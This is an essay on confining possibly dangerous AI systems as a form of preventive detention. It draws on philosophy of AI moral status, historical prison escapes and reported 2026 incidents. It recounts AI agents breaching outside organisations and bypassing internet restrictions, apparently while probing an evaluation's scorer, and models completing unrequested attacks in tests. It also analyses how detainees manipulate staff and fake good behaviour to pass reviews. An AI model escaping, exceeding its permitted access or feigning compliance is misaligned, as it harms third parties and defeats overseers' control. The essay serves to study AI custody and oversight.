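# Who bears the risk when a confined AI system may be more capable than its overseers

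## Detention as a way of sharing risk, and the case of AI

Preventive detention is the confinement of someone because of harm they may do, not as punishment for something they have already done. Examples include quarantine, involuntary psychiatric commitment and pre-trial detention. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) cites all three as restrictions of liberty that human rights law already governs in the interests of public safety. In each case the custodian, whoever holds the detainee and decides the conditions, has to act before anyone knows whether the harm would have come.

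The custodian can err by holding someone who would have been safe (wrongful confinement, a false positive) or by releasing someone who is dangerous (wrongful release, a false negative). The detainee bears the harm of wrongful confinement and the public bears the harm of wrongful release, so any rule about whom to detain divides risk between them.

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, 50 are dangerous, and an assessment flags 80% of the dangerous people and 10% of the safe ones. A custodian who confines everyone flagged will hold 40 dangerous people and 95 safe people, and will release 10 dangerous people. If the custodian demands stronger evidence, so that the assessment flags only half of the dangerous people and 2% of the safe ones, wrongful confinements fall from 95 to 19 and wrongful releases rise from 10 to 25. Choosing a cut-off requires a value judgment about how many safe people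 may lose their liberty to prevent one wrongful release. Legal systems build that judgment into their rules on who must prove danger or safety, and how strong the proof must be.

Of the two errors, mistaken release is also easier to discover than mistaken detention. If a released person hurts somebody, the mistake is obvious, but a safe person in custody has no comparable way to show that release would have been fine.

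### The two presumptions

This arrangement makes sense only if the custodian can hold detainees and assess how dangerous they are. Holding them requires walls, locks and guards that work well enough to keep them away from the public. Assessing them requires telling dangerous detainees from safe ones better than chance, and noticing when a dangerous detainee has become safe.

If the custodian cannot hold the detainee, detention burdens the detainee and protects the public very little. If the custodian cannot assess the danger, the harm is less visible but just as real. Suppose the dangerous people among the 1,000 learn to pass the assessment as often as the safe ones, so that it flags 10% of each group. The custodian then holds 5 dangerous people and 95 safe ones, and releases 45 dangerous people. The safe people are no better off than they were under the first cut-off, and the public has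 lost most of its protection. Moving the cut-off won't help, because it would only change how many people the custodian picks at random.

Human custodians fail at both tasks some of the time, as when prisoners escape or psychiatrists misjudge patients. A detainee who could reliably cause such failures would be new.

A capability asymmetry exists when the detainee is better than the custodian at something custody depends on, such as persuasion, planning or recognising tests. This is much narrower than general superiority, because it applies to a particular detainee, a particular custodian and a particular task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has no such asymmetry, because custody does not depend on chess. If a system finds software flaws faster than the engineers who built its enclosure, there is an asymmetry between the system and those engineers. There might not be one between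 the system and a better-staffed agency, or between the system and the same engineers once they have disconnected the machine from every network, since custody then no longer depends on finding flaws.

The custodian's tools also matter. Alexander and Simon suggest that a trusted AI system could carry out the safety review of a potentially dangerous one. Their example is Scientist AI, a design from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues that would be very good at solving problems but have few means of acting on the world and few lasting goals of its own. Such a reviewer might help a custodian close a gap that human staff could not. But the custodian would then need grounds for trusting the reviewer, so part of the problem of assessment would shift to the reviewer.

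### What it means to confine an AI system

A custodian, here the developer or a public body, can confine an AI system by restricting what it reaches, for instance by cutting it off from the internet or running it in a simulated environment. The custodian can also limit whom the system communicates with, down to a handful of staff or nobody at all, or stop it from running. Suspension stops the system but keeps its weights (the numbers set by training that determine how it behaves) and its state (its memory and work in progress), so that the custodian can restart it later. Deletion destroys the weights and state. No prison has anything quite like suspension, and Alexander and Simon base much of their case for an off-switch on it.

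It is harder to say who the detainee is when the prisoner is an AI system than when it is a human, who has one body in one place. A large language model, the kind of system behind current chatbots, is a single set of weights from which a company may run a vast number of short-lived copies on different servers. Alexander and Simon point out that each copy can take on a range of personas, and they do not think the resemblance between personas makes them one lasting individual who could answer for its past acts. Confining "the system" could therefore mean stopping one conversation, stopping all of them, or locking up the weights. They expect the question to be easier for some robots, such as one that keeps its long-term memory and does all its thinking on its own hardware, runs no other system's thinking there, and has no backup.

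### Whether there is anyone to wrong

Detaining an AI system raises a moral question about the system itself only if it is a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. If it isn't, confining it may still be a mistake, because the developer loses revenue and users lose a useful tool. But a cautious custodian could confine any number of safe systems without wronging them.

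*Sentient AI in robots and agents*, a paper on how to gather evidence about AI sentience, distinguishes moral patienthood from sentience and consciousness, which people often confuse with it. Sentience is experience that matters to the welfare of whoever has it, such as suffering or pleasure. Consciousness is broader and includes experience of any kind, along with related abilities such as reporting on one's own states. Whether a system has either property is a question of fact, even if it is hard to answer, while calling the system a moral patient is a claim about how others ought to treat it.

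Personhood is a higher standard, which Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, defines as moral standing fully equal to that of an ordinary human being. A being that falls short of it can still have a moral claim against being confined, and many states protect animals by law without treating them as persons. Alexander and Simon's proposed criteria for legal personhood include reasoning, autonomy, an identity that lasts over time and sentience or consciousness, as well as a robust inclination to act morally and the ability to keep promises. They accept that a system nobody could align with acceptable values would probably not qualify, and that the law would then be no obstacle to switching it off. Under these criteria, a system might be able to suffer from confinement yet have no claim to a person's legal protections because it is dangerous.

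Schwitzgebel argues that an AI system could be a moral patient, and even a person. His first premise is that if two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain why. His second is that some possible AI systems would differ from humans in no relevant respect. Those systems would therefore deserve similar consideration. The argument depends mainly on the second premise, which he defends against several objections, including that a machine must lack consciousness and that a being which owes its existence to its makers has a weaker claim on them. He answers the objection about makers by arguing that people who create such a being owe it more than they owe a stranger, much as parents owe more to their children.

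That argument concerns possible systems, and there is much less agreement about actual ones. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think it reasonable to give real credence to the view that some present-day systems have wellbeing, and they warn that the uncertainty may never go away. Some of it is ethical, about whether wellbeing requires consciousness and whether it consists only of pleasure. Even if those questions were settled, we might still not know whether an AI system can feel pleasure. *Artificial Persons* (2026) surveys philosophers who think consciousness may not be necessary, including Ladak, who concludes that sufficiently complex preferences and goals might be enough for moral standing. If Ladak is right, this matters for confinement, because a system's goals can be frustrated whether or not it feels anything. *AI Welfare Risks*, accepted by *Philosophical Studies*,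 concludes that restricting the behaviour of near-future AI systems could harm them.

*Against AI Welfare* (2025), a comment by researchers at several European and American institutions, rejects the whole approach. It criticises the growing movement for AI welfare and proposes a different test of who is entitled to care, one that puts living beings ahead of AI systems. Some US states have already moved to ban AI personhood, according to MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work. The same review reports forecasts that give a probability of at least 4.5% that conscious AI existed in 2025, and of 50% that it will exist by 2050. These forecasts are opinions, which are a reason to take the question seriously but don't show which system, if any, is conscious.

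Nobody has shown that any current system is a moral patient. Schwitzgebel assumed in January 2023 that the systems at the time fell far short of personhood, but his leading example was GPT-3, which is now several generations old. Alexander and Simon, writing in October 2026, still judge that large language models do not meet the leading criteria for personhood. Personhood is a more demanding status than moral patienthood, so their judgement leaves open whether such a model has some lesser interest that confinement could harm.

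A custodian may thus have to act without knowing whether the system is dangerous or whether confining it could wrong it. Schwitzgebel describes the second uncertainty as a dilemma. Treating such systems as persons risks sacrificing real human interests for entities that have no interests worth the sacrifice, while refusing to do so risks seriously wronging beings who are persons. Detention also risks two errors that harm different parties, but in the case of AI there may be no one for wrongful confinement to harm.

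### Emma

Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, avoid the problem of status by choosing a case where the answer is fairly clear. Their character Emma is a whole-brain emulation, a computer system that mirrors the causal structure of a human brain. In the story, set in 2080, the company OpenMind builds her from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. By the time OpenMind releases her, she matches or exceeds a normal adult in mental ability, and well-established evidence indicates that she is conscious.

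During development, OpenMind keeps Emma in a high-security research centre and in virtual environments inside it. When staff ask, she says she would prefer to leave. Security measures immediately stop her when she tries to escape, and they stay in place around the clock even after her attempts become rare. Bradley and Saad argue that confinement severely curtails a prisoner's freedom even when the prisoner isn't trying to get out. In their view, it wrongs innocent human prisoners, so it also wrongs Emma, who is innocent. Wrongful confinement is one of ten wrongs they list, alongside deception, surveillance and destruction, and they argue that a developer would have to avoid or justify every one.

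The step about innocence is the most open to challenge. In a criminal trial, the court must release a defendant who did not commit the offence. But everyone in quarantine, a form of preventive detention, is innocent in that sense, and few people believe quarantine is wrongful. Emma's innocence shows that OpenMind cannot justify holding her as a punishment, but an argument against holding her at all must also address the danger she might pose.

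Bradley and Saad discuss danger when they consider destroying Emma, but not when they consider confining her. They argue against treating her destruction as self-defence because she poses no immediate and significant threat, and they compare it to assassinating innocent scientists because their abilities could lead to catastrophe if misused. They concede that Emma, deployed without testing, may be far riskier than any ordinary person. But they say OpenMind can hardly appeal to self-defence, since it created her knowing this.

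The comparison with the scientists is weaker when applied to confinement, since a government that may not kill a person on suspicion may sometimes detain that person for a while. The point about who created the danger carries over better, at least against the developer. It has less force against a public body acting for people who had no part in making Emma and who would bear the harm if she turned out to be dangerous. These people can fairly ask that somebody keep the risk away from them. Whether Emma or OpenMind should bear the burden of doing so is a separate question, and Bradley and Saad's argument gives a good reason to put as much of it as possible on OpenMind, for example by requiring the company to pay for roomier and more closely guarded confinement.

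They think compensating Emma would not justify harming her, even if her life were good for her on balance, perhaps because OpenMind gave her plenty of pleasure. They doubt that companies would pay for such compensation. They also borrow Schwitzgebel's point that someone who punches a colleague cannot justify it by having supported her pay rise. And benefiting one copy of Emma does not compensate another copy that OpenMind has already deleted.

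Two features of the story bear on the presumptions about custody. First, OpenMind can hold Emma easily but has more trouble assessing her. It monitors her thoughts, erases her memories and rolls her back to earlier states, which no prison governor has ever been able to do, but she has a reason to behave well in order to get out, whatever her real goals are. Second, Emma experiences far more time than passes outside. The stage of training that ends with her first limited release lasts about ten million subjective years, which is just under two years by an outside clock. A yearly review of her detention, which would be generous by human standards, would therefore happen roughly once every five million subjective years.

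Few readers will expect brain emulations soon, and Bradley and Saad do not claim that Emma's case is typical. They pose the same ten challenges for advanced successors of current AI systems, where the evidence of consciousness would be weaker. To cover these systems, they set a low threshold in the preprint of their paper, where a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it is a moral patient. They add that one can wrong a being without harming it, by taking undue moral risks. A custodian who confined such a system without a good reason would then act wrongly even if the system turned out to have no interests. But the threshold is easy to meet, and a small chance of wronging a machine is surely a weaker reason against confining it than the near-certainty of wronging Emma.

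They conclude that developers should delay creating such systems until someone has resolved these issues. They explicitly do not recommend creating wholly unaligned systems instead. Delay has no counterpart in human detention, where the detainee already exists when the custodian has to choose. A developer can avoid both wrongful confinement and wrongful release by not creating the system, but only as long as every other developer holds back too.

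### Confining every system, or only some

If developers create systems that may be moral patients, a blanket ban on confining them would be reckless, but permission to confine them all for any reason would ignore the detainee's interests. In *Is There a Tension Between AI Safety and AI Welfare?* (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims draw a useful distinction between confining all AI systems by default and confining particular systems on credible evidence that they are dangerous. MINT Lab considers the discovery of the tension between safety and welfare to be the sharpest conceptual contribution of the recent literature.

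Confinement on evidence resembles ordinary preventive detention. The custodian has a reason that concerns this detainee, someone else can examine the reason, and the confinement ought to end when the reason does. Default confinement puts the whole risk of error on the AI systems. Every safe system loses its freedom so that the public need not rely on anyone's judgement about which ones are safe. Human law allows something similar in an emergency, as when a health authority quarantines everyone who arrives on a ship with an infected passenger. But a quarantine ends whether or not the passengers cooperate, because the incubation period runs out and those who are still healthy go home. Default confinement of an AI system has no equivalent period, so somebody has to decide, on some ground, that the system is safe.

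The distinction therefore assumes that custodians can assess danger. Where they can, confining only the systems that give cause for concern spares the safe ones and adds little risk to the public. That policy is weaker when systems outmatch their custodians at recognising tests or at persuasion, since the most dangerous systems may be the ones that leave no credible evidence. Custodians in that position can argue for confining every system by default, an argument a prison service could almost never make about the general population. Default confinement does serious harm if the systems are moral patients, because a safe system would stay confined only because its custodian could not tell that it was safe.

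Due process requires the state to follow fair procedures before it restricts someone's rights. Alexander and Simon's paper of October 2026 is the fullest attempt so far to apply it to dangerous AI persons. They take no position on whether anyone should build such persons. They argue from US law that courts could recognise an AI system's rights and still uphold a mandatory off-switch, provided the switch suspends the system and a safety review follows.

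## Whether custodians can hold the detainee

An off-switch protects the public only if the custodian still controls the system when the switch is needed. Alexander and Simon's proposal therefore depends on the first of the two presumptions, that custodians can hold whoever they detain. Governments and prison services have sometimes failed to do this, and in 2026 AI developers did too.

The reasons for the failures matter more than their number. If the custodian could reasonably have prevented an escape, the escape does not show that the detainee is impossible to hold. For example, if an officer left a gate unlocked, the walls may have been good enough. A rough test is whether the detainee would still be inside if the custodian had carried out the measures it had already decided on.

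### Napoleon on two islands

Napoleon was barely a prisoner on Elba. The 1814 Treaty of Fontainebleau, which he and the Allied powers concluded after his defeat, made him sovereign of the island, and within a year he had sailed back to France and retaken the throne. Opposition members of the House of Commons asked why nobody had stopped him. According to Hansard, the record of debates in the British Parliament, a member named Abercrombie argued in April 1815 that Britain should have watched Napoleon's movements closely, because his hopes rested on the people and army of France, whom he could rouse only in person.

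Lord Castlereagh, the foreign secretary, answered that nothing in the treaty entitled the Allies to watch Napoleon. He had also argued that even the whole British navy could not seal off Elba. Abercrombie thought this a poor excuse for keeping no watch, since British ships could have called at the island's ports every day.

By either man's account, the custodian had hardly tried to hold Napoleon. Napoleon's ability played a part earlier, when the Allies settled the terms. Castlereagh had defended the treaty as necessary, arguing that the French army was still attached to Napoleon. Abercrombie doubted this, since the Allies had 140,000 men against at most 50,000 at Fontainebleau. If Castlereagh was right, the influence over soldiers that made Napoleon dangerous also got him weak custody.

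After Waterloo the British government sent Napoleon to St Helena, in the South Atlantic, and Parliament then gave the detention a legal basis. An archive listing at the Massachusetts Historical Society includes two Acts of 11 April 1816, one concerning Napoleon and one regulating contact with the island. In a Lords debate of March 1817, recorded in Hansard, Lord Holland, who opposed the detention, recalled that ministers had called it necessary for the peace of Europe because of recent events there and Napoleon's character. So Parliament put the blame on the prisoner, though the measures taken were mostly posting guards and controlling mail.

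Lord Bathurst, the minister responsible for the colonies, read the instructions to the Lords. The governor had to open every letter to or from Napoleon and his companions. While ships were in sight, Napoleon had to stay inside a line of sentinels and could not meet the islanders. At first he could walk or ride unescorted within a twelve-mile circuit. The authorities cut this to eight miles because, according to Bathurst, Napoleon had been tampering with the inhabitants. Bathurst also refused to let him choose his newspapers freely, because people had already tried to communicate with him through them.

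All this was expensive. Holland put the cost at between £100,000 and £200,000 a year, though he admitted he might be wrong. In a debate in Hansard's *Napoleon Buonaparte*, another critic asked for the accounts of the staff, troops and warships stationed at the island.

Napoleon died on St Helena in 1821, still in custody. His guards could hold him without being better generals or politicians than he was because an ocean separated him from the French army, leaving him few ways to use his abilities. This is only one case, and Bathurst was defending his own department when he described the rules. Distance also worked because Napoleon could be in only one place. A developer that moves an AI system to a remote, disconnected machine gains the same protection only if no copy of the weights exists elsewhere.

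Bathurst saw how such custody might weaken. Napoleon disliked having sentinels watch him walk in his garden, so the governor, Sir Hudson Lowe, had moved them where they would not look at him. Bathurst asked the Lords to imagine Napoleon escaping from the garden and Lowe explaining that he had removed the sentinels because they hurt the general's feelings.

### The Maze

Something close to that happened at the Maze, a maximum-security prison in Northern Ireland that held the largest concentration of terrorist prisoners in Western Europe. On 25 September 1983, armed Provisional IRA prisoners took over one of its blocks, and 38 of them then rode to the main gate in the food lorry. Thirty-five got past the perimeter. Prisoners stabbed one officer, James Ferris, who died. They stabbed four other members of staff and shot two. *Report of Inquiry into the Security Arrangements at HM Prison, Maze*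 (Hennessy, 1984), by the chief inspector of prisons, explained how they had escaped, including what they did to the staff before they produced a gun. Nineteen of the escapers were still free when it appeared.

Hennessy found the physical security generally good, except at the main gate and in the block's communications room. The prisoners therefore had to undermine the human side of security, which they did by deliberate conditioning, the prison term for getting officers used to small liberties until they stop being alert. Many officers in the block had become complacent, and the block had a reputation for being "liberal". Staff had made three of the men who led the takeover orderlies, who cleaned, did odd jobs and could move about more freely than other prisoners.

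On the day, the orderlies began with ordinary requests. One asked a senior officer for a private word about a personal problem. Another asked to sweep the lobby, and an officer unlocked the gate for him. He later made the same request at the compound entrance, and the officer there let him in too. The prisoners controlled the whole block within about twenty minutes, without anyone raising the alarm.

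Hennessy thought the prisoners had planned the early stages of the escape with great care and the later ones poorly. Much of what helped them was routine neglect, such as unlocked grilles and unattended posts. The lorry passed two internal gates without a search. When an officer held in the gate lodge pressed an alarm button, control room staff called back and accepted the answer, given at gunpoint, that it was an accident. They raised the alarm at 4.12 p.m., about seven minutes after he pressed the button, which was just too late. Proposals for fixing the main gate had been with the Northern Ireland Office since January 1982.

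James Prior, the secretary of state for Northern Ireland, told the Commons that, according to Hennessy's findings, the escape could not have happened if staff had followed the procedures (Hansard). Hennessy did not go that far. He listed the physical defects first and found that some of the procedures were themselves flawed. Prior was also defending his decision not to resign, which gave him a reason to prefer blaming the staff rather than the rules.

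A minister said in Hansard (1984) that the government had accepted every recommendation and appointed a special team to carry them out. A later answer in Hansard (1984) said that 43 of the 73 had been fully implemented by July 1984. Hennessy had asked for closer control over who became an orderly, for staff to learn about manipulation, and for the prison to stop leaving high-risk prisoners in the same cell or wing for too long. A new gate complex would take longer to build. Hennessy wrote that a prison is only as secure as the weakest member of its staff, and that nobody could guarantee absolute security "without resort to inhumane and unacceptable methods".

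### Whitemoor

Whitemoor prison, in Cambridgeshire, had a prison within the prison, the Special Secure Unit, for inmates the service considered most likely to escape and most dangerous if they did. On 9 September 1994 six men, five of them IRA prisoners, escaped from the unit, which staff had believed was escape-proof. They had two guns and wounded an officer. Police and prison staff recaptured them all, the last two after about an hour and a half. Staff shortages do not explain the escape, since seven officers were on duty for ten prisoners and four of the officers were playing Scrabble, according to a London Review of Books review of the official inquiry.

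Sir John Woodcock, a former chief inspector of constabulary, led that inquiry, and the government published his *Report of the enquiry into the escape of six prisoners* (1994) in December. Michael Howard, the home secretary, quoted it at length in Hansard (1994). Prisoners first challenged the staff when the unit had been open for three days, over the searching of visitors. They got what they wanted, and Woodcock called it a "victory for inmate power" that they then built on.

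The concessions that followed were sometimes absurd. Officers went shopping for prisoners and let them cover the window of the hobbies room, first with a sheet and then with net curtains. The escapers probably made their equipment in that room. The prison suspended compulsory rub-down searches of visitors in 1992, after IRA prisoners and their families objected, and officials and a minister passed the question back and forth for 17 months. Cells held too many belongings for officers to search properly, yet the prison reported in its statistical returns that every required search had taken place.

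That last detail is perhaps the most worrying. A custodian can recover from a lapse it knows about, but Whitemoor's managers, and anyone above them who relied on the returns, had figures showing that custody was working.

Woodcock blamed the escape partly on intimidation. Officers worked at close quarters with men whose associates had attacked the homes and families of prison staff in Northern Ireland, so the prisoners did not need to threaten anybody openly. The Independent reported that he found staff "intimidated" and "confused". But he also wrote that the Prison Service needed above all "to comply with its own written instructions". He thought the escape could have succeeded equally well on any other day, which implies that it did not require much ingenuity.

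Howard stressed the point about written instructions, which suited him because it blamed people who had disobeyed rules rather than ministers. His opponent, Jack Straw, quoted other passages, in which Woodcock described confusion at every level about what ministers, headquarters and governors were each responsible for. According to The Independent's *Litany of blunders led to jail escape*, Woodcock also criticised Home Office ministers.

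The service closed the unit for rebuilding, and Howard accepted all 64 recommendations. He added personal alarms for staff, more detection equipment on the walls and better records of which staff might be a security risk. A year later General Sir John Learmont reviewed the results and found "a sea change for the better" at Whitemoor, the government told the Lords (Hansard, 1995). No staff faced formal disciplinary action over the escape, according to a ministerial answer (Hansard, *Whitemoor Prison*).

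Both prisons would probably have held if staff had followed their instructions, but staff let the rules lapse partly because prisoners had spent months or years manipulating them. The test of whether existing measures would have worked is therefore too crude for these cases, which it would class as failures of care. A prisoner who can charm or frighten an officer out of searching a visitor is better than that officer at something custody depends on, even if an inquiry later records a breach of procedure.

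### The AI incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is a running copy of a model that works through a task by itself using software tools. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI was the agents' custodian and had been testing their ability to hack, but it did not establish that they had probably carried out the attack until 20 July, about a week after it ended. This timeline comes from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and press coverage.

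METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation* in the same month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. To METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. If so, they got out as a by-product of that effort, unlike the prisoners at the Maze, whose sole aim was to escape.

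On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency, July 2026). Malicious code from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (Reuters, September 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September.

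The UK government's AI Security Institute has studied similar behaviour in simulation. It tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber-safety filters switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, The Next Web, September 2026). These rates give some idea of how often the models will exceed their instructions when they can. They don't show whether a well-built enclosure would hold the models, and because the filters were off, they are a poor guide to the product that the public uses.

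Both companies changed their practice, which disrupted some of their work. OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Even so, on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and then announced a much wider pause, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026).

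### What the failures are evidence of

The Anthropic breaches are the clearest case of a careless custodian. They resulted from a misconfigured evaluation, and a correctly configured one might have contained the same models. The error also came before the models did anything, so conditioning like that at the Maze is an unlikely explanation. However, this account comes from the company, which would presumably rather admit to a faulty set-up than to a product it cannot contain.

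The Hugging Face breach is harder to classify because the agents were up against both Hugging Face's defences and their own enclosure. They beat Hugging Face's defences, which is good evidence that they were better at attacking than the company was at defending, but it doesn't show whether they could have beaten a competent enclosure. Their situation also differed from that of ordinary prisoners, because OpenAI had set them to work on hacking to measure how good they were at it, and prisons don't give their most dangerous inmates tools for escaping to test their abilities.

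The September incident comes closest to showing that OpenAI truly could not hold the system. OpenAI had already tightened its controls by then, and one of its restrictions still failed. But one failure does not show that every available restriction would fail, and this time OpenAI did stop the run. The case that the detainee cannot be contained will become much stronger if such incidents continue after competent outsiders have checked the enclosures.

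Evidence from incidents is also biased in two directions. It makes custody look worse than it is, because nobody holds an inquiry into the thousands of days on which a prison kept everybody in, or into the evaluations that ended with the model still in its enclosure. But escapes that nobody notices are also missing from the record, and Whitemoor's returns and OpenAI's late discovery suggest that custodians can be slow to notice. It is hard to say which bias is larger. The second should grow as systems get better at concealment, and a custodian who tests an enclosure on a system that can recognise a test may learn little from the system's good behaviour.

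The record so far supports only the claim that confinement has failed for both humans and AI systems, often because custodians made avoidable mistakes. This is not enough to show that advanced AI systems cannot be held. Napoleon's case suggests why. He escaped from Elba, where he was barely guarded, but the British government then guarded him closely on Saint Helena, and he remained there until he died.

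### The careless custodian as part of the asymmetry

A critic can reply that what matters to the public is the gap in capability between the detainee and its actual custodian, not an ideal one. A custodian who keeps leaving gates open is outmatched, even if a better one might hold the detainee.

The same carelessness also leads to more escapes when the system is more capable. The expected number of escapes is the number of evaluations, multiplied by the share that contain an error, multiplied by the chance that the system exploits an error. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 evaluations and leaves a way out in 1% of them. A system that exploits 5% of such errors will escape 0.5 times on average, while a more capable system that exploits 90% of them will escape nine times. To get back to 0.5 escapes, the developer would have to cut its errors from one evaluation in 100 to one in 1,800. A standard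 of care that was tolerable for one generation of systems can therefore be inadequate for the next.

The history of prisons gives some reason to doubt that custodians improve quickly. Prisoners broke out of Belfast's Crumlin Road prison two years before the Maze escape, as a speaker in the Lords pointed out (Hansard, 1984). The investigator of that breakout blamed a failing security system and human error, including staff who did not apply existing procedures strictly enough, according to a Northern Ireland Office summary (1981). Hennessy's findings on the Maze escape had been available for a decade when, after the Whitemoor escape, the Prison Service in England sent an official to the Maze to learn how to manage such prisoners better, as that official recalls in the Counter Extremism Project's *Rapid Review Managing Threat of Violent Extremism in Prisons* (2025).

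Three weeks after publishing Woodcock's report, Howard returned to the Commons to explain how three men had escaped from Parkhurst (Hansard, 1995). Investigators concluded that this escape, too, could have succeeded at any time, according to The Independent's *'Chapter of errors' led to Parkhurst escape*.

Better equipment helps, but people still have to use it. In the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies' *The Future of the Special Secure Units*, a writer for the *Prison Service Journal* guessed, before the Woodcock inquiry reported, that it would recommend more technology and tighter procedures. The writer warned that custody would still depend on somebody promptly noticing that something was not quite right. AI developers can automate more of this work than a prison can, though people still have to configure the monitors and act on the alarms.

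Some custodians do improve after an escape. Learmont found real improvement at Whitemoor within a year, and the British government isolated Napoleon on St Helena after he had escaped once. AI developers have had only a few months since July, which is too little time to tell whether they will improve too. Unlike Bathurst, they also have a motive for running risks. Napoleon had no work to do on St Helena, so isolating him cost only money. A developer wants its systems to do useful work, and most useful work needs some access to the outside world. The systems are therefore in much the same position as the Maze's orderlies, whose jobs gave them the freedom of movement that the escape required.

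The critic's reply is therefore right about the danger. People who would suffer from an escape are entitled to judge custody by how well it works in practice, and a developer cannot reassure them by saying that the last failure was avoidable.

It does much less to show what the custodian may do to the detainee. If the weakness lies in careless set-up, the custodian can spend more, let outsiders inspect its enclosures, run fewer dangerous tests or hand the system to a more competent custodian. These remedies put the burden on the party that made the mistake, whereas harsher confinement or deletion puts it on the system. Howard told the Commons that his measures after Whitemoor would make the lives of the most dangerous prisoners "less comfortable". Some of the discomfort was clearly necessary, since nobody could search a cell full of boxes. But he also announced cuts in the private cash that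 prisoners could spend. The cuts were part of a system of earned privileges that the service had planned before the escape, and that system would apply to prisoners who had never tried to get out.

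## What good behaviour proves when the detainee can recognise a test

A custodian who can hold a detainee securely must still decide when to release them, and usually bases that decision on good behaviour. Parole boards read reports of a prisoner's conduct, and AI developers test a model before releasing it to the public. But good behaviour is evidence of safety only if a dangerous detainee would probably have behaved worse. A dangerous detainee who recognises the test and knows what the examiner hopes to see may behave just as well as a safe one.

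### The arithmetic of a passed review

Suppose a custodian holds 1,000 detainees, of whom 100 are dangerous. Before any review, each detainee has a 10% probability of being dangerous (the prior probability). A safe detainee passes a review 95% of the time, so 855 of the 900 safe ones pass. If a dangerous detainee passes 20% of the time, 20 of the 100 dangerous ones pass. Of the 875 who pass, 20 are dangerous, so one pass lowers the probability of danger from 10% to about 2.3%.

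If the dangerous detainees get better at feigning and pass 90% of the time, then 90 of them pass out of the 1,000 detainees reviewed, along with the same 855 safe ones. A detainee who passes now has a 90 in 945, or about 9.5%, chance of being dangerous. The chance was 10% before the review, so the custodian learns almost nothing from a pass.

Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability that governs how evidence should change a belief, gives the general form:

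odds of danger after the evidence = odds of danger before it × likelihood ratio

The odds of danger are the probability of danger divided by the probability of safety, here 1 to 9. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the detainee is dangerous divided by its probability if the detainee is safe, and a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. For a passed review, the ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, when dangerous detainees feign badly, and 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, when they feign well.

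| How often a dangerous detainee passes | Probability of danger after one pass | After five passes | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.3% | 0.005% | 64% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 0.4% | 53% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 7.8% | 18% |
| 95% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Repeating the review helps a great deal when faking good behaviour is hard, but very little when it is easy. To bring the probability of danger below 1%, a custodian needs two consecutive passes if dangerous detainees pass 20% of the time, and 45 if they pass 90% of the time. A safe detainee who fails one review in twenty by chance has only about a 10% chance of passing 45 in a row, so requiring 45 passes would keep most safe detainees in custody. Whether 1% is the right level for release is a separate question about the standard of proof.

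Even these figures overstate how much the custodian can learn from repeated reviews, because they treat the reviews as independent. Whatever got a dangerous detainee through the first review will probably work at the second, especially if the same people ask the same questions. Suppose the 20% pass rate arises because one dangerous detainee in five can always fool the reviewers and the other four never can. The first review then catches every dangerous detainee who can't fool the reviewers, and the next four reviews catch no more. After five passes, the probability that the detainee is dangerous is still between 2% and 3%, hundreds of times higher than the 0.005% in the table.

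A detainee's ability to recognise a test makes a pass weaker evidence of safety. The ability is not itself a sign of danger, since a safe detainee may recognise the test equally well and pass it honestly. But the safe detainee bears part of the burden of this uncertainty, because it has done everything the custodian asked and is hardly any closer to release.

### Psychopathy and parole

Prisons offer some evidence on whether dangerous people do better at reviews than they should. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose traits include a lack of remorse and, often, superficial charm, so psychopathic prisoners are a natural group to study. Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009), in *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, reviewed the files of 310 men in the Canadian federal system. Offenders with psychopathy were 2.5 times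 more likely than the others to get conditional release when they applied. According to *Get out of jail early in Canada*, an article in Maclean's, about 90 of the men counted as psychopaths, and they had committed more offences and were more likely to reoffend than the others.

If those results hold generally, a parole board's approval is slight evidence that an offender is in the riskier group, because that group obtained approval more often (a likelihood ratio above 1). However, a review of files can show who was released but not how they persuaded the board. The paper's abstract treats the idea that psychopathic offenders succeed by putting on an act as part of its prediction. Their success rate supports that idea indirectly at best, since the board members might have responded to something else in the applications.

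*Psychopathy and sexual aggression management implications*, a study from Massachusetts, gives a reason for caution about assuming that charm fools parole boards. It covers 207 men from a treatment centre for sex offenders, scored on the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, a standard rating scale. One part of the scale measures interpersonal and emotional traits, including charm, and the other measures an impulsive, antisocial way of life. The researchers found no relation between scores on the interpersonal part and the boards' decisions. Men with high scores on the antisocial part were more likely to be selected for gradual release, which the researchers had not expected. Among those men, the ones with stronger interpersonal and emotional traits were less likely to be released. Psychopathy also did not predict reoffending in this sample, perhaps because so many of the men had offended against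 children.

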